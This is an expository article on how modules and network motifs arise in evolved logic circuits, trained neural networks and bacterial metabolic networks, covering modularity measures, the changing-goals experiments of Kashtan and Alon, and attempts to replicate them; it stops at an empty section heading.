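# How Modules and Network Motifs Arise in Evolved and Trained Networks

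## What modules and network motifs are, and how they are measured

A network is a set of nodes and the connections between them. The nodes may be genes, nerve cells, logic gates in a circuit or the artificial neurons ("units") of a neural network, and a connection means that one node can affect another. A module is a group of nodes that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. A network motif is a much smaller wiring pattern, usually of three or four nodes, that occurs significantly more often than it would by chance. Biologists have found both in living things, from the gene regulation of bacteria to the nervous system of a worm. Engineers put modules into their designs on purpose, but nobody designed the wiring of a bacterium or chooses the individual connections inside a trained neural network. Selection or training might produce modules and motifs unaided, or only under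 particular pressures, such as changing goals, penalties for connections or limits on their length.

Much of the thinking on modules goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who described nearly decomposable systems in 1962. One of his examples is a building. Thick walls insulate it from the outside, thinner walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Within hours, the cubicles in each room settle at a common temperature, almost regardless of the temperatures in neighboring rooms. Over days the rooms even out too, and that slower process depends only on each room's average temperature. In any nearly decomposable system, each part is approximately independent of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate.

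Simon also argued that such systems should be common, and *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of the biological evidence, opens with his argument. Two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and has to start again whenever the telephone rings. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, loses only a little work at each interruption, and finishes in a fraction of the time. Evolution should likewise make faster progress if finished parts are preserved while the next one evolves. According to the review, however, modular designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, and the best design for a given job is often not modular, so it is not obvious why selection for performance alone would produce modules.

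### Wiring, function and position

The same review notes that biologists use "module" for a densely connected group of nodes, a set of genes that are active together, or a sequence that evolution has conserved. Three kinds of modularity matter for neural networks. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall into groups, judging from the wiring alone. Functional modularity is the degree to which groups of units serve distinct tasks or subtasks, judging from their activity or from what happens when they are removed. Anatomical modularity means that units with the same function also connect strongly to each other and lie close together.

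A network of six units is enough to pull these apart. Let the units form two triangles, with a single connection from a corner of one to a corner of the other. Structurally this is about as modular as six units can be. Now let the network receive pictures and output the colour and the shape of the object in them, and suppose that after training one triangle processes the left half of every picture and the other the right half. Switching off either triangle damages both answers. With respect to colour and shape the network has no functional modules, however neat its wiring. (A researcher who tested left against right would find two, so a verdict on functional modularity always depends on the list of tasks that somebody chose to test.)

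Suppose instead that one triangle handles colour and the other handles shape. The wiring now matches the function. But if the six units sit in a row, with colour and shape units alternating, the network still lacks anatomical modularity, because units with the same function are not next to each other. Most artificial networks have no anatomy in this sense, since their units have no positions unless a researcher assigns them.

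A unit's function can also be ambiguous. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They then grouped the units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) by how similar their functions were. Four of their eight similarity measures were "upstream", based on how units respond to inputs, and four were "downstream", based on how units affect the output. Measures of the same type usually agreed on which units belonged together, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream measures. Two units can therefore respond similarly to inputs but affect the output differently. Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may have no natural subtasks, and a task with clearer parts might make the two kinds of grouping more similar.

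### Q, and why a high Q proves little by itself

For structural modularity the standard score is Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004) introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Take some division of the network into modules. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that chance would put there:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

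Here $L$ is the number of connections in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of connections. The squared term is the share of connections expected inside the module if the ends were joined at random while every node kept its degree. Without this term, putting all nodes in one module would give the highest possible score, because every connection would fall inside it. Subtracting the term reduces that score to 1 − 1 = 0.

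For the two triangles, $L$ = 7. Each triangle has 3 connections inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. So each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, and Q ≈ 0.36. The Q of a network is the highest Q of any possible division. Finding it exactly takes too long for large networks, so a program searches for a good division and reports the best one it finds.

A Q of 0.36 does not by itself show that a network has modules. Newman and Girvan wrote that networks with strong community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7, but Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed in *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks* that random networks can also score above 0.3. They took networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a connection and searched for the best division. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance per pair, a network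 has about 400 connections. If the nodes are split at random into seven equal groups, each group should contain about 8 connections, but the best division into seven groups has about 36 in each. By their formulas, that gives a Q of roughly 0.5, the same as for a network built with seven real modules, in which two nodes of the same module are more than twenty times as likely to connect as two nodes of different modules.

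Any one division of a random network into modules is very unlikely to place many connections inside the modules. But there are so many possible divisions that some do so by chance, and a search for the best division finds them.

*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have since proved about Q in random networks. Large random networks in which every node has exactly three connections almost always have a Q between 0.667 and 0.790, which is near or above the top of Newman and Girvan's typical range. As random networks get denser, their Q falls in proportion to one over the square root of the average degree. (Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a somewhat faster fall.) So sparse networks score higher than dense ones, other things being equal, and any pressure that removes connections can raise Q without making the network more organised. Geometry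 can also produce a high Q. A plain ring of n nodes, in which each node connects only to its two neighbours, has a Q of about 1 − 2/√n, or 0.8 for a hundred nodes. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns against comparing the Q of networks of very different sizes, because the maximum usually rises with size.

The remedy is to compare a network with suitable random networks. (Comparing its best division with random divisions of the same network is no good. Those score below zero on average, as McDiarmid and Skerman point out, so almost any network would pass.) Qm builds the comparison into the score:

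$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average Q of randomized networks with the same degrees, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest Q that any such network can reach. A network with a Qm of 0 is no more modular than chance, and one with a Qm of 1 is as modular as its degrees allow. There are exactly 54 ways to wire the six labelled nodes of the two triangles so that each node keeps its degree. The Q values of these networks average about 0.18, and none exceeds the triangles' own 0.357, so the triangles have a Qm of 1. The 200-node random network has a higher raw Q than the triangles but a Qm near 0. The results of the 2005 experiment on evolved circuits are given in Qm, which makes them easier to trust than results given in raw Q.

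Even after rescaling, Q has a resolution limit, meaning that maximizing it misses small modules in large networks. Suppose the two joined triangles are an isolated piece of a larger network. It follows from a theorem that McDiarmid and Skerman present that the division with the highest Q separates the triangles if the whole network has 24 connections or fewer and merges them if it has 25 or more, even though the triangles are identical in both cases. If a search for the highest Q finds no small modules, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

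### Motifs and the null model

In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) introduced motifs as patterns of connections that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomized networks. They found motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. Connections in this work have a direction, so the patterns are easiest to draw with arrows. Three of the patterns come up often.

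In the feed-forward loop, node A affects node C both directly (A → C) and through node B (A → B → C). The diamond, also called the bi-parallel motif, has four nodes. A connects to B and C, which both connect to D, so a signal from A splits in two and comes together again at D. The bifan also has four nodes and four arrows but only two levels, with A and B each connecting to both C and D.

To decide whether such a pattern counts as a motif, one first counts how often it occurs in the real network, then counts it in a large number of randomized ones. The set of randomized networks is the null model. *Graph and Network Theory in Physics* (2013) gives the usual measure of the difference, the Z-score:

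$$Z=\frac{N_{\text{real}}-\langle N_{\text{random}}\rangle}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

The numerator is the real count minus the null model's average count, and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ is the standard deviation of the null model's counts. If a network contains 40 feed-forward loops and its randomized versions contain 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then Z = 6, and the network has far more of these loops than chance would explain.

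Whether a pattern counts as a motif depends on which properties of the network the randomization keeps. The standard choice, which *Characterization of complex networks* describes, keeps the degree of every node. A program can do this by picking two connections, A → B and C → D, exchanging their ends to get A → D and C → B, and repeating the swap many times. Keeping degrees matters because a node with dozens of outgoing connections will take part in many small patterns however the rest of the network is wired, and the null model should already include those patterns. Other choices are defensible and can give different results. In *DIA-MCIS* (2007), an article on software for randomizing gene networks, whether some patterns qualified as motifs depended on how the program treated genes that regulate themselves.

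With the standard null model, the gene networks of the bacterium *E. coli* and of yeast have the feed-forward loop and the bifan as motifs. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has both of these and the diamond. Food webs have the diamond and simple three-step chains. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* reports that this pattern has led some researchers to connect motifs with function. Genes and neurons both process information, so perhaps they share motifs that are good for processing it. The counts alone cannot establish this, because a high Z-score shows only that a pattern is more common than the null model is likely to produce by chance. Selection may have favoured the pattern, or the way the network grew may have happened to produce it.

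### How networks change, and how to test their parts

Experiments on where modules and motifs come from use two main ways of changing a network. The first, a genetic algorithm, imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random networks, each encoded as a string of symbols that serves as its genome. The program runs every network on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. Networks with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. The copies carry random mutations, such as a connection that now leads to a different node, and many algorithms also combine the genomes of two parents. This process repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. The procedure does not reward modular wiring in itself. A mutation that makes the wiring more modular spreads if it raises the score, or if it happens to be in a genome that does well for other reasons.

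Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern neural networks, changes a single network in small steps. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and a loss function $E$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training examples. For each weight $w$, calculus gives the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Each step then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

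$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The starting point is often a network in which each unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and ordinary training seldom brings a weight to exactly zero. This makes structural modularity harder to judge than in an evolved circuit, where a connection is either there or not. Researchers have to discard weights below some cutoff or use a version of Q that counts strong connections for more.

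L1 regularization can remove surplus connections by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, $\lambda\sum|w|$. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force regardless of its size, so a weight that contributes little to the task ends up at or very near zero. Weight decay, or L2 regularization, penalizes the squares of the weights instead. Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights, whereas L1 leaves few connections. This makes L1 the simplest connection cost for a trained network. The resulting sparse network isn't necessarily modular, because the remaining connections can link any parts of it.

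In the digit networks of Lange and colleagues, L1 regularization raised functional modularity only modestly, about as much as weight decay did. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised it the most, although they had predicted that it would lower the score. Their explanation is that dropout makes groups of units into near-copies of each other, presumably so that the network can tolerate losing any one of them. The copies form tight clusters, which raises the score even though the network has no clearer division of labour than before.

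An ablation tests function more directly. The experimenter switches off a unit or a group of units, or replaces its activity with something uninformative such as its average, and measures how much each of the network's abilities declines. The evidence is strongest when removing two groups has opposite effects. If removing group A ruins the colour answers but spares the shape answers, and removing group B does the reverse, the two groups probably serve different functions. If removing A harms colour and removing B harms nothing, the result is less informative, because B may be idle or other units may take over its function. An ablation can also suggest a function that the group doesn't have, since the group may only pass on a signal that other units compute. Removing enough units of any kind will harm some ability, so a careful experimenter also removes random groups of the same size for comparison.

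### What is at stake for interpretability

Modules would make it much easier for interpretability researchers to understand how neural networks work inside. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units that might interact. If it divides into ten modules of 100 units, only 49,500 of those pairs lie inside a module, and researchers can study each module separately and summarise what passes between them, as with the rooms in Simon's building. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some encouragement. It reports modularity in systems that nobody designed to be modular, and suggests that modularity is a general principle of how intelligent systems are organised.

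This convenience depends on the groups in a network's wiring matching the groups that perform each function. If they match, a researcher can easily find modules from the weights alone and then study what each one does. They don't match in the network whose triangles split the picture into left and right, so someone looking for a colour module there would find that a triangle does half of each task. Simon also suggested that complex systems without such a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. The modules that people find in networks could therefore partly reflect what people are able to notice.

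## Logic circuits and small neural networks evolved under changing goals

When researchers evolve circuits or neural networks on a computer, the results work but are usually too tangled to divide into parts or understand easily. Yet biologists find modules at many scales in organisms, which also evolved. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, add that even a modular starting design does not last in a typical simulation. Modules can be connected in so many ways that some new connection almost always raises fitness, and after enough of these the modules are gone. If natural selection works roughly like the simulations, the simulations must lack something that keeps organisms modular.

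One possible cause of modularity is environmental change. Real environments vary, but most simulations keep the same task throughout. In *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002) suggested that modularity arises in response to variation and grows with the logarithm of the rate of change. Each of their simulated organisms was a grid of 64 numbers (−1, 0 or +1) that turned eight environmental variables into eight traits. A zero means that a variable has no effect on a trait, so they took a large share of zeros as a sign of modularity. About a third of the numbers were zeros at the start, and the share rose when the environment changed quickly.

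Gardner and Zuidema (2003), in *Is evolvability involved in the origin of modular variation?*, found another reason for the zeros. The ideal value of every trait in these simulations was either +1 or −1. A row of eight zeros always produces a trait of 0, which misses the ideal by 1. A row with no zeros can produce anything from −8 to +8 and misses by about 2.5 on average. Zeros therefore raised fitness whether or not they created modules. Gardner and Zuidema reran the simulation without mutation, so that selection could only choose among the starting grids and no lineage could benefit from being adaptable. The share of zeros still rose, reaching 36% at the fastest rate of change.

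Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, tested a narrower idea on networks with a real task. The goals changed over time, but every goal combined the same subtasks. They measured modularity with Qm but did not use it to calculate the networks' fitness.

### Evolving a circuit

The first networks were logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it outputs 1. Enough of these gates wired together can compute any logical function, and the wiring determines which function a circuit computes.

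In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) used the same kind of circuit and described its genome in detail. A 104-bit string specifies the wiring of up to twelve gates. Each wire can start at any of sixteen places (the circuit's four inputs or the twelve gates), so four bits can specify its source, and the 24 gate inputs would take up 96 bits. The wiring may include feedback from a gate's output to an earlier gate. In the 2008 runs, 5,000 circuits evolved for 100,000 generations, with an average of 0.7 mutations per genome per generation.

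The main goal Kashtan and Alon set for their circuits was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W). XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the circuit should output 1 only if X differs from Y and Z differs from W. Fitness is the share of the sixteen possible inputs for which the circuit gives the right answer, minus a penalty for using more gates than a set limit. The right answer is 0 for twelve of the sixteen inputs, so a circuit that always outputs 0 already scores 0.75, and the evolution of interest happens between 0.75 and 1.

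Some populations had this goal throughout. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations between the AND version and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). The two goals have the same subtasks, X XOR Y and Z XOR W, and differ only in how they combine the results. Kashtan and Alon called such goals modularly varying goals. The correct answers differ whenever exactly one of the XORs is 1, which happens for eight of the sixteen inputs, so a perfect circuit's score drops from 1 to 0.5 when the goal switches.

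### Inside the XOR module

The smallest circuit that computes X XOR Y from NAND gates has four of them:

$$a=\text{NAND}(X,Y),\quad b=\text{NAND}(X,a),\quad c=\text{NAND}(Y,a),\quad d=\text{NAND}(b,c)$$

Gate d gives the circuit's output. When X = 1 and Y = 0, gate a outputs 1 because its inputs are not both 1. Gate b receives X = 1 and a = 1, so it outputs 0. Gate c receives Y = 0, so it outputs 1. Gate d then receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1, which is correct because X and Y differ. If X and Y are both 1, gate a outputs 0, so b and c both output 1 and d outputs 0.

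This module contains two feed-forward loops and a diamond, but no bifan. X affects b both directly and through a, which makes one feed-forward loop. Y affects c both directly and through a, which makes the other. Gate a sends its output to b and c, which both feed d, and this makes the diamond.

A circuit with two such modules has at least four feed-forward loops and two diamonds. Add three gates for the OR, and the whole circuit has eleven gates and 20 distinct connections. On a rough estimate, a random network with the same degrees would contain fewer than one feed-forward loop and fewer than one diamond. So an experimenter who chooses NAND gates and a goal with two XORs, and who gets a circuit with a separate module for each XOR, should expect these patterns to be motifs. That part of the motif result follows from the choice of gate and goal. (What motifs show about biological networks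 is a dispute of its own.)

### Fixed goals against changing goals

With the fixed goal, 36 of 50 runs found a perfect circuit. The circuits had an average Qm of 0.12, barely above that of randomized networks. With goals that switched every 20 generations, all 50 runs succeeded, and Qm averaged 0.54. After each switch, the population took about five generations to reach a perfect score again, so it had a perfect circuit for the current goal about three quarters of the time.

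Kashtan and colleagues later published typical examples of both kinds. A circuit evolved under the fixed AND goal has ten gates and no visible parts. A circuit evolved under changing goals has eleven gates in three groups: one computes X XOR Y, one computes Z XOR W, and the third combines the results with AND or OR, depending on the goal. Each group in the wiring performs one subtask, so structural and functional modularity coincide in these circuits, as an interpretability researcher would hope.

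The second test used small neural networks with four layers. Their input was a picture of four by two pixels, a very simple retina. The networks had to report whether the left and right halves both contained an object, meaning one of certain four-pixel patterns. In the varying version, the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", so the subtasks again stayed the same. Qm averaged 0.15 with the fixed goal and 0.35 with changing goals, a rise about half as large as in the circuits.

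The bifan and the diamond were common in the modular retina networks, while some other patterns were rarer than in random networks. The architecture probably explains some of this too. If connections run only from one layer to the next, bifans and diamonds can occur, but a feed-forward loop cannot, because its direct connection would have to skip a layer.

### Three controls

Kashtan and Alon also switched between random goals with no shared subtasks to test whether any change of goal would produce modules. No modules appeared. Kashtan and colleagues call the usual result of such switching evolutionary confusion, meaning that the population finds no good solution to either goal.

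In the second control, Kashtan and Alon took circuits that had become modular under changing goals, then held the goal fixed while selecting for small size. The circuits lost their modularity. Parter and colleagues ran a related test with the goal (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W), measuring how readily a single mutation turned a circuit into one for another function with the same division into parts. The circuits lost this ability within a few tens of generations after the goal stopped changing. They write that even slight pressure for small circuits is enough, but the pressure in their reported runs was not slight, since they subtracted 0.2 from a circuit's fitness for every gate beyond ten. The straightforward modular circuit for this goal has eleven gates, so it would lose more fitness than a ten-gate circuit that gets three of the sixteen answers wrong. These runs show that modules disappear when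 the goal is fixed and modular circuits are penalized for their size, but they are weaker evidence that a fixed goal alone would remove modules.

The third control tested whether modularity alone produces motifs. Kashtan and Alon evolved networks with no task, selecting them only for reaching the same modularity score as the task-solving ones. Networks evolved this way had no significant motifs, so the motifs in the original experiment must have come from the tasks and the components. For the circuits, the four-gate XOR module is an obvious source.

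### Why tangled designs usually win

Modular designs are rare and often not optimal. Kashtan and colleagues think that both facts make evolution under a fixed goal more likely to produce non-modular networks.

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a follow-up by the same group, describes circuits evolved for the fixed goal (X EQ Y) AND (W EQ Z), where EQ is 1 if its two inputs are equal. Evolution produced a non-modular circuit of eleven gates, and no smaller circuit solves the problem. The obvious modular design has twelve NAND gates, with five in each of the two EQ modules and two for AND. The non-modular circuit saves a gate by using some gates for more than one purpose.

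But economy can't be the whole explanation. For the AND goal with two XORs, the obvious modular design needs 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates, as many as the tangled circuit that Kashtan and colleagues show, so selection for small size favors neither. Tangled circuits probably evolve here because there are so many of them that a population wandering until it finds any perfect circuit will usually find a tangled one.

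### Why changing goals favour modules

Suppose a circuit has two XOR modules with outputs A and B, and a third module that computes A OR B:

$$p=\text{NAND}(A,A),\quad q=\text{NAND}(B,B),\quad r=\text{NAND}(p,q)$$

Now the goal switches to AND. Moving the second input of p from A to B, and the second input of r from q to p, gives p = NAND(A,B) and r = NAND(p,p), which is A AND B. This moves two wires and leaves q unused, but the eight gates in the XOR modules are unchanged. Parter and colleagues found that circuits evolved under changing goals usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt to an earlier goal.

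A tangled circuit may have no wire that carries X XOR Y, so a new final step would have nothing to combine. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new goal, even though it had the same kind of subtasks.

Selection can act on this difference. After a switch, the circuits a few rewirings from a solution recover first and leave the most descendants. The same happens when the goal switches back. Kashtan and Alon suggest that over many switches the population moves into a region of possible networks where solutions to all the goals are close together, and that the networks in this region are modular. This requires no foresight, because every step is ordinary selection for the current goal.

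Kashtan and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve on paper. The "organism" is a matrix **A** that turns an input vector **v** into an output vector **Av**, and the goal is an output **u**:

$$F=F_0-|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}|^2-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2$$

$F_0$ is the highest possible benefit. The second term penalizes wrong outputs, and the third is a small penalty on the size of the matrix entries. A modular matrix has nonzero entries only in blocks along its diagonal, so each group of outputs depends on its own group of inputs.

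With two inputs and two outputs, the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The first row of the matrix must satisfy $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$, which gives a line of solutions. The modular solution is (1, 0), where the first output copies the first input and ignores the second. The solution with the smallest penalty is (½, ½), which mixes the two inputs. The second row works the same way, so the total penalty is 2ε for the modular matrix and ε for the tangled one. A fixed goal therefore leads to the tangled matrix.

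The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first row must then satisfy $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$, and the solution with the smallest entries is (½, −½), another mixture. The lines of solutions for the two goals cross only at (1, 0), so together the goals determine the modular solution, which neither does alone. From (0, 0), the steepest way up under the first goal leads to (½, ½). After a switch to the second goal, the steepest way up from there leads to (1, 0). Switching back changes almost nothing, because (1, 0) satisfies both goals. If the switching stops, the matrix drifts slowly back to a mixture.

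The model also explains why random goals fail to produce modularity. In larger versions, each goal still has a line (or a higher-dimensional plane) of solutions, but the solutions for two random goals almost never meet. Switching then leaves the matrix near the place where they come closest, which is usually a poor solution to both. Occasionally they meet at a non-modular point, and evolution quickly settles on that matrix, which satisfies both goals. Parter and colleagues found the same in circuits. Some pairs of non-modular goals had solutions only a few mutations apart, and the circuits adapted rapidly at every switch without becoming modular.

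This qualifies the result of the 2005 experiment. Changing goals push a population towards designs that suit all the goals, and these designs are modular if the experimenter chose goals with shared subtasks. The network's modules then match those subtasks. Changing the goals still mattered, since fixed goals with the same subtasks did not produce modules. But the dependence on shared subtasks implies that an environment without recurring subtasks should produce no modules, however often it changes.

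The form of the penalty also matters. Squaring the entries makes the penalty smaller when an effect is spread over many small connections, as weight decay does in a trained network. In the two-by-two example, a penalty on absolute values would be the same for the tangled and the modular matrix, though Kashtan and colleagues report that this kind of penalty leads to similar conclusions in general. A penalty for each connection would reverse the order that squaring gives, because the tangled matrix has four connections and the modular one has two. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* describes experiments in which such a penalty produced modules by itself.

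### Faster evolution

One would expect a moving target to be harder to hit. But fourteen of the fixed-goal runs in 2005 never found a perfect circuit, while every run with changing goals did. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, studied this directly. They counted the generations that a random population needed to reach a perfect solution, and defined the speedup as the time under a fixed goal divided by the time under goals that switched between the same goal and related ones:

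$$S=\frac{T_{\text{fixed}}}{T_{\text{varying}}}\sim \left(T_{\text{fixed}}\right)^{0.7}$$

The exponent is 0.7 ± 0.1 for logic circuits and ranged from 0.7 to 1 across the models that Kashtan, Noor and Alon tried. The speedup is therefore greatest for the hardest goals. With an exponent of 0.7, a goal that takes ten times as long as another when fixed has about five times the speedup, so it takes only about twice as long when goals vary. Changing goals at random seldom helped, and then only mildly.

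Kashtan and colleagues propose that a fixed goal leaves a population on plateaus, where most mutations don't affect fitness and selection gives no direction. When the goal changes, a plateau for the old goal can be a slope for the new one. In the two-by-two model, the line of solutions is such a plateau. With ε = 0.01, the matrix approaches the line about 200 times faster than it moves along it. When goals keep changing, the matrix moves quickly between two lines of solutions instead of slowly along one.

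The model and the simulations measure slightly different things, though. In the model, a fixed goal is solved almost as soon as the matrix reaches the line, and the slow part is the search for the solution with the lowest penalty. The simulations measure only the time to the first perfect solution, whatever its penalty. The model therefore shows how switching can get a population off a plateau, but not why a population under a fixed goal takes so long to find any solution. Kashtan and colleagues note that their model lacks the many plateaus and local peaks where a population can get stuck in a real circuit problem, and they expect these to make the advantage of changing goals even larger.

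Parter and colleagues report that the useful rates of switching between goals span several orders of magnitude. If goals change too rarely, each period is like a run with a fixed goal, and if they change too fast, the population has no time to adapt to any of them.

### Goals the circuits had never met

Parter and colleagues tested whether a population that had switched between two goals a thousand times had evolved more than an easy way to switch between two circuits. Their goals all had the form f(g(X,Y), h(W,Z)), where f combines the results of g and h. After evolution, they set a goal of the same form in which one of the three functions was new, such as AND in place of an XOR. They then had circuits compete in one population, half of them evolved under changing goals and half under a fixed goal. Over 20 such goals, the descendants of the changing-goal circuits took over in about 70% of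 runs. They took over in about 75% when the new goal combined old functions in a new way. When the goal was a random function of the four inputs, the two groups had equal chances.

So the advantage extends to new tasks only if they divide into parts the same way the old ones did. The genomes partly explain why. In one evolved circuit, two of the genome's 104 positions carried most of the information about which goal was current, and a mutation at either one switched a module from XOR to EQ.

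Parter and colleagues also measured how far the effects of mutations spread, which is the closest this work comes to an ablation. They divided each circuit into modules by its wiring, mutated the genome one position at a time, and recorded how much the gates' outputs changed. In circuits evolved under changing goals, a mutation altered 14% of the outputs in its own module and 1% of those in other modules. In circuits evolved under a fixed goal, the figures were 12% and 4%. This is better evidence of functional modularity than the wiring diagram alone, because it shows that a disturbance in one module mostly stays there. The effects were mostly local in the fixed-goal circuits too, so the two kinds of circuit differ in degree.

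The modular circuits were more adaptable, but they usually had more gates than necessary, and a random mutation was more likely to change what they computed. The fixed-goal circuits were therefore more robust to mutation, even though modules are often thought to make a system robust.

### Do natural environments change this way?

Kashtan and Alon's explanation applies to living things only if their environments present the same subtasks in new combinations. In the summary of his doctoral thesis on this work, Kashtan gives eating, moving and mating as examples of functions that an animal needs everywhere, though in different forms. An animal in a new habitat may have to eat different food but still be able to breathe in the same way.

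*Evolution of Modularity*, an essay often cited by AI alignment researchers, collects further examples from a textbook by Alon. Bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others, and which chemicals matter varies between species. They have separate parts for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in every cell, has had almost the same job throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. The theory predicts this contrast, but examples chosen after the fact are weak support, and the essay's author had seen no quantitative evidence that environments vary in the required way. Even in simulations, attempts to reproduce the benefits of changing goals in other systems have had mixed results.

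## Tests of the changing-environment explanation

The main evidence that changing goals produce modules comes from one research group's simulations of very small networks. Other researchers have since tried to repeat one of the experiments, looked for the effect in living species, and varied the goals of networks trained by gradient descent.

### Repeating the retina experiment

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to repeat the retina experiment. They evolved small neural networks either with the fixed goal "left and right" or with a goal that alternated between this and "left or right". Kashtan and Alon had found modular networks under the alternating goal, but the team found non-modular networks under both. Trying different mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods did not make the networks modular.

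The team described the replication as mostly failed. They had not tried the logic circuits, where the original effect was largest, and their method for choosing parents was simpler than the original. They doubted that the simpler method mattered, because an effect general enough to explain modules in biology shouldn't depend on such details. Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it, so the team invited others to test the circuits.

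The team gave two possible explanations for their result. Their algorithm may have been unable to find the modular solutions, or fast switching between the same two goals may favour networks that are good at that one switch. A modular network has to change only its final step when the goal changes, but some tangled network may need even fewer changes. For example, a network could compute the answers to both goals in a tangled way and select one of them with a single connection. One mutation would then be enough at every switch, without separate modules for the two halves of the picture.

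Some evidence from circuits counts against this second explanation. In the 2008 competitions, circuits that had evolved under two alternating goals usually beat fixed-goal circuits on new goals that divided into parts the same way. Circuits that were good only at one particular switch should not have had this advantage. The team drew the goals from a large set with the same subtasks and never used the same goal twice, so that no network could specialise in a particular switch.

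### Bacteria from constant and varied habitats

Living species provide a test that doesn't depend on the settings of a simulation. A cell's metabolism is a network whose nodes are chemicals and whose connections are the reactions that turn one chemical into another. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, compared these networks in 117 species of bacteria. They grouped the species' habitats into six classes, ranked by how variable they considered them, from the inside of a host (least variable) to soil (most variable). The networks' modularity, measured by Qm, rose with the variability of the habitat (correlation 0.63).

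One of their examples fits the theory well. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine (an amino acid) and purines (components of DNA), although both pathways turn the same starting chemical into the same intermediate product. When its surroundings supply histidine or purines, *E. coli* needs only one of the two pathways. The related bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and always has to make histidine for them, so its purine pathway can rely on the histidine pathway for the intermediate product, and the two have partly merged. A constant goal seems to have allowed a smaller and less modular design, as in the circuits.

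The correlation itself is less convincing. Three of the six classes contain 105 of the 117 species, and only three species live in soil. The bacteria that depend on a host also tend to have small networks, and small networks tend to be less modular. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 nodes, but it fell to 0.24 when they controlled for network size statistically.

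Network size was harder to separate from habitat in a larger sample. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, studied 806 microbes using networks whose nodes are enzymes, the proteins that carry out the reactions. They found the same trend in modularity across habitats, but the number of enzymes followed an identical trend. Even their normalized modularity score correlated with the number of enzymes at 0.85. When they compared only species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat made a significant difference in 4 of 16 groups. Chance alone would produce about one, so a small effect may remain.

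Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, found a more basic problem: the correlation between habitat and modularity disappeared when the study used an updated database of known reactions. Across 115 of the original bacteria, the correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the database and −0.03 with the updated one.

The update had added 59% more chemicals to the average network. In bacteria from varied habitats, a larger share of the new connections joined chemicals that were already in the network, which probably made the modules less distinct. In bacteria that depend on a host, more of the new connections belonged to entirely new pathways. The original correlation therefore probably resulted from incomplete data. Takemoto does not rule out an effect of habitat, since the six habitat classes may be a poor measure of how much conditions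 vary.

Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, found a similar result in animals. The study compared 11 fly and 14 mammal species, measuring habitat variability by the range of climates in which each species lives. Only one correlation supporting the theory remained after a correction for common ancestry. It was in the enzyme networks of flies, and the share of duplicated genes explained it better than habitat did. With so few species, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

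The bacterial studies also differ on whether modules in the wiring correspond to biological functions. Parter and colleagues found that in species from varied habitats, most modules each matched a single metabolic function. Zhou and Nakhleh found modules that were well separated in the wiring but did not correspond to specific biological functions.

Even a solid correlation would have been a weak test of the theory, because the habitat classes rank how much conditions vary, whereas Kashtan and Alon's explanation requires the same subtasks to recur in new combinations.

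### Must the change itself be modular?

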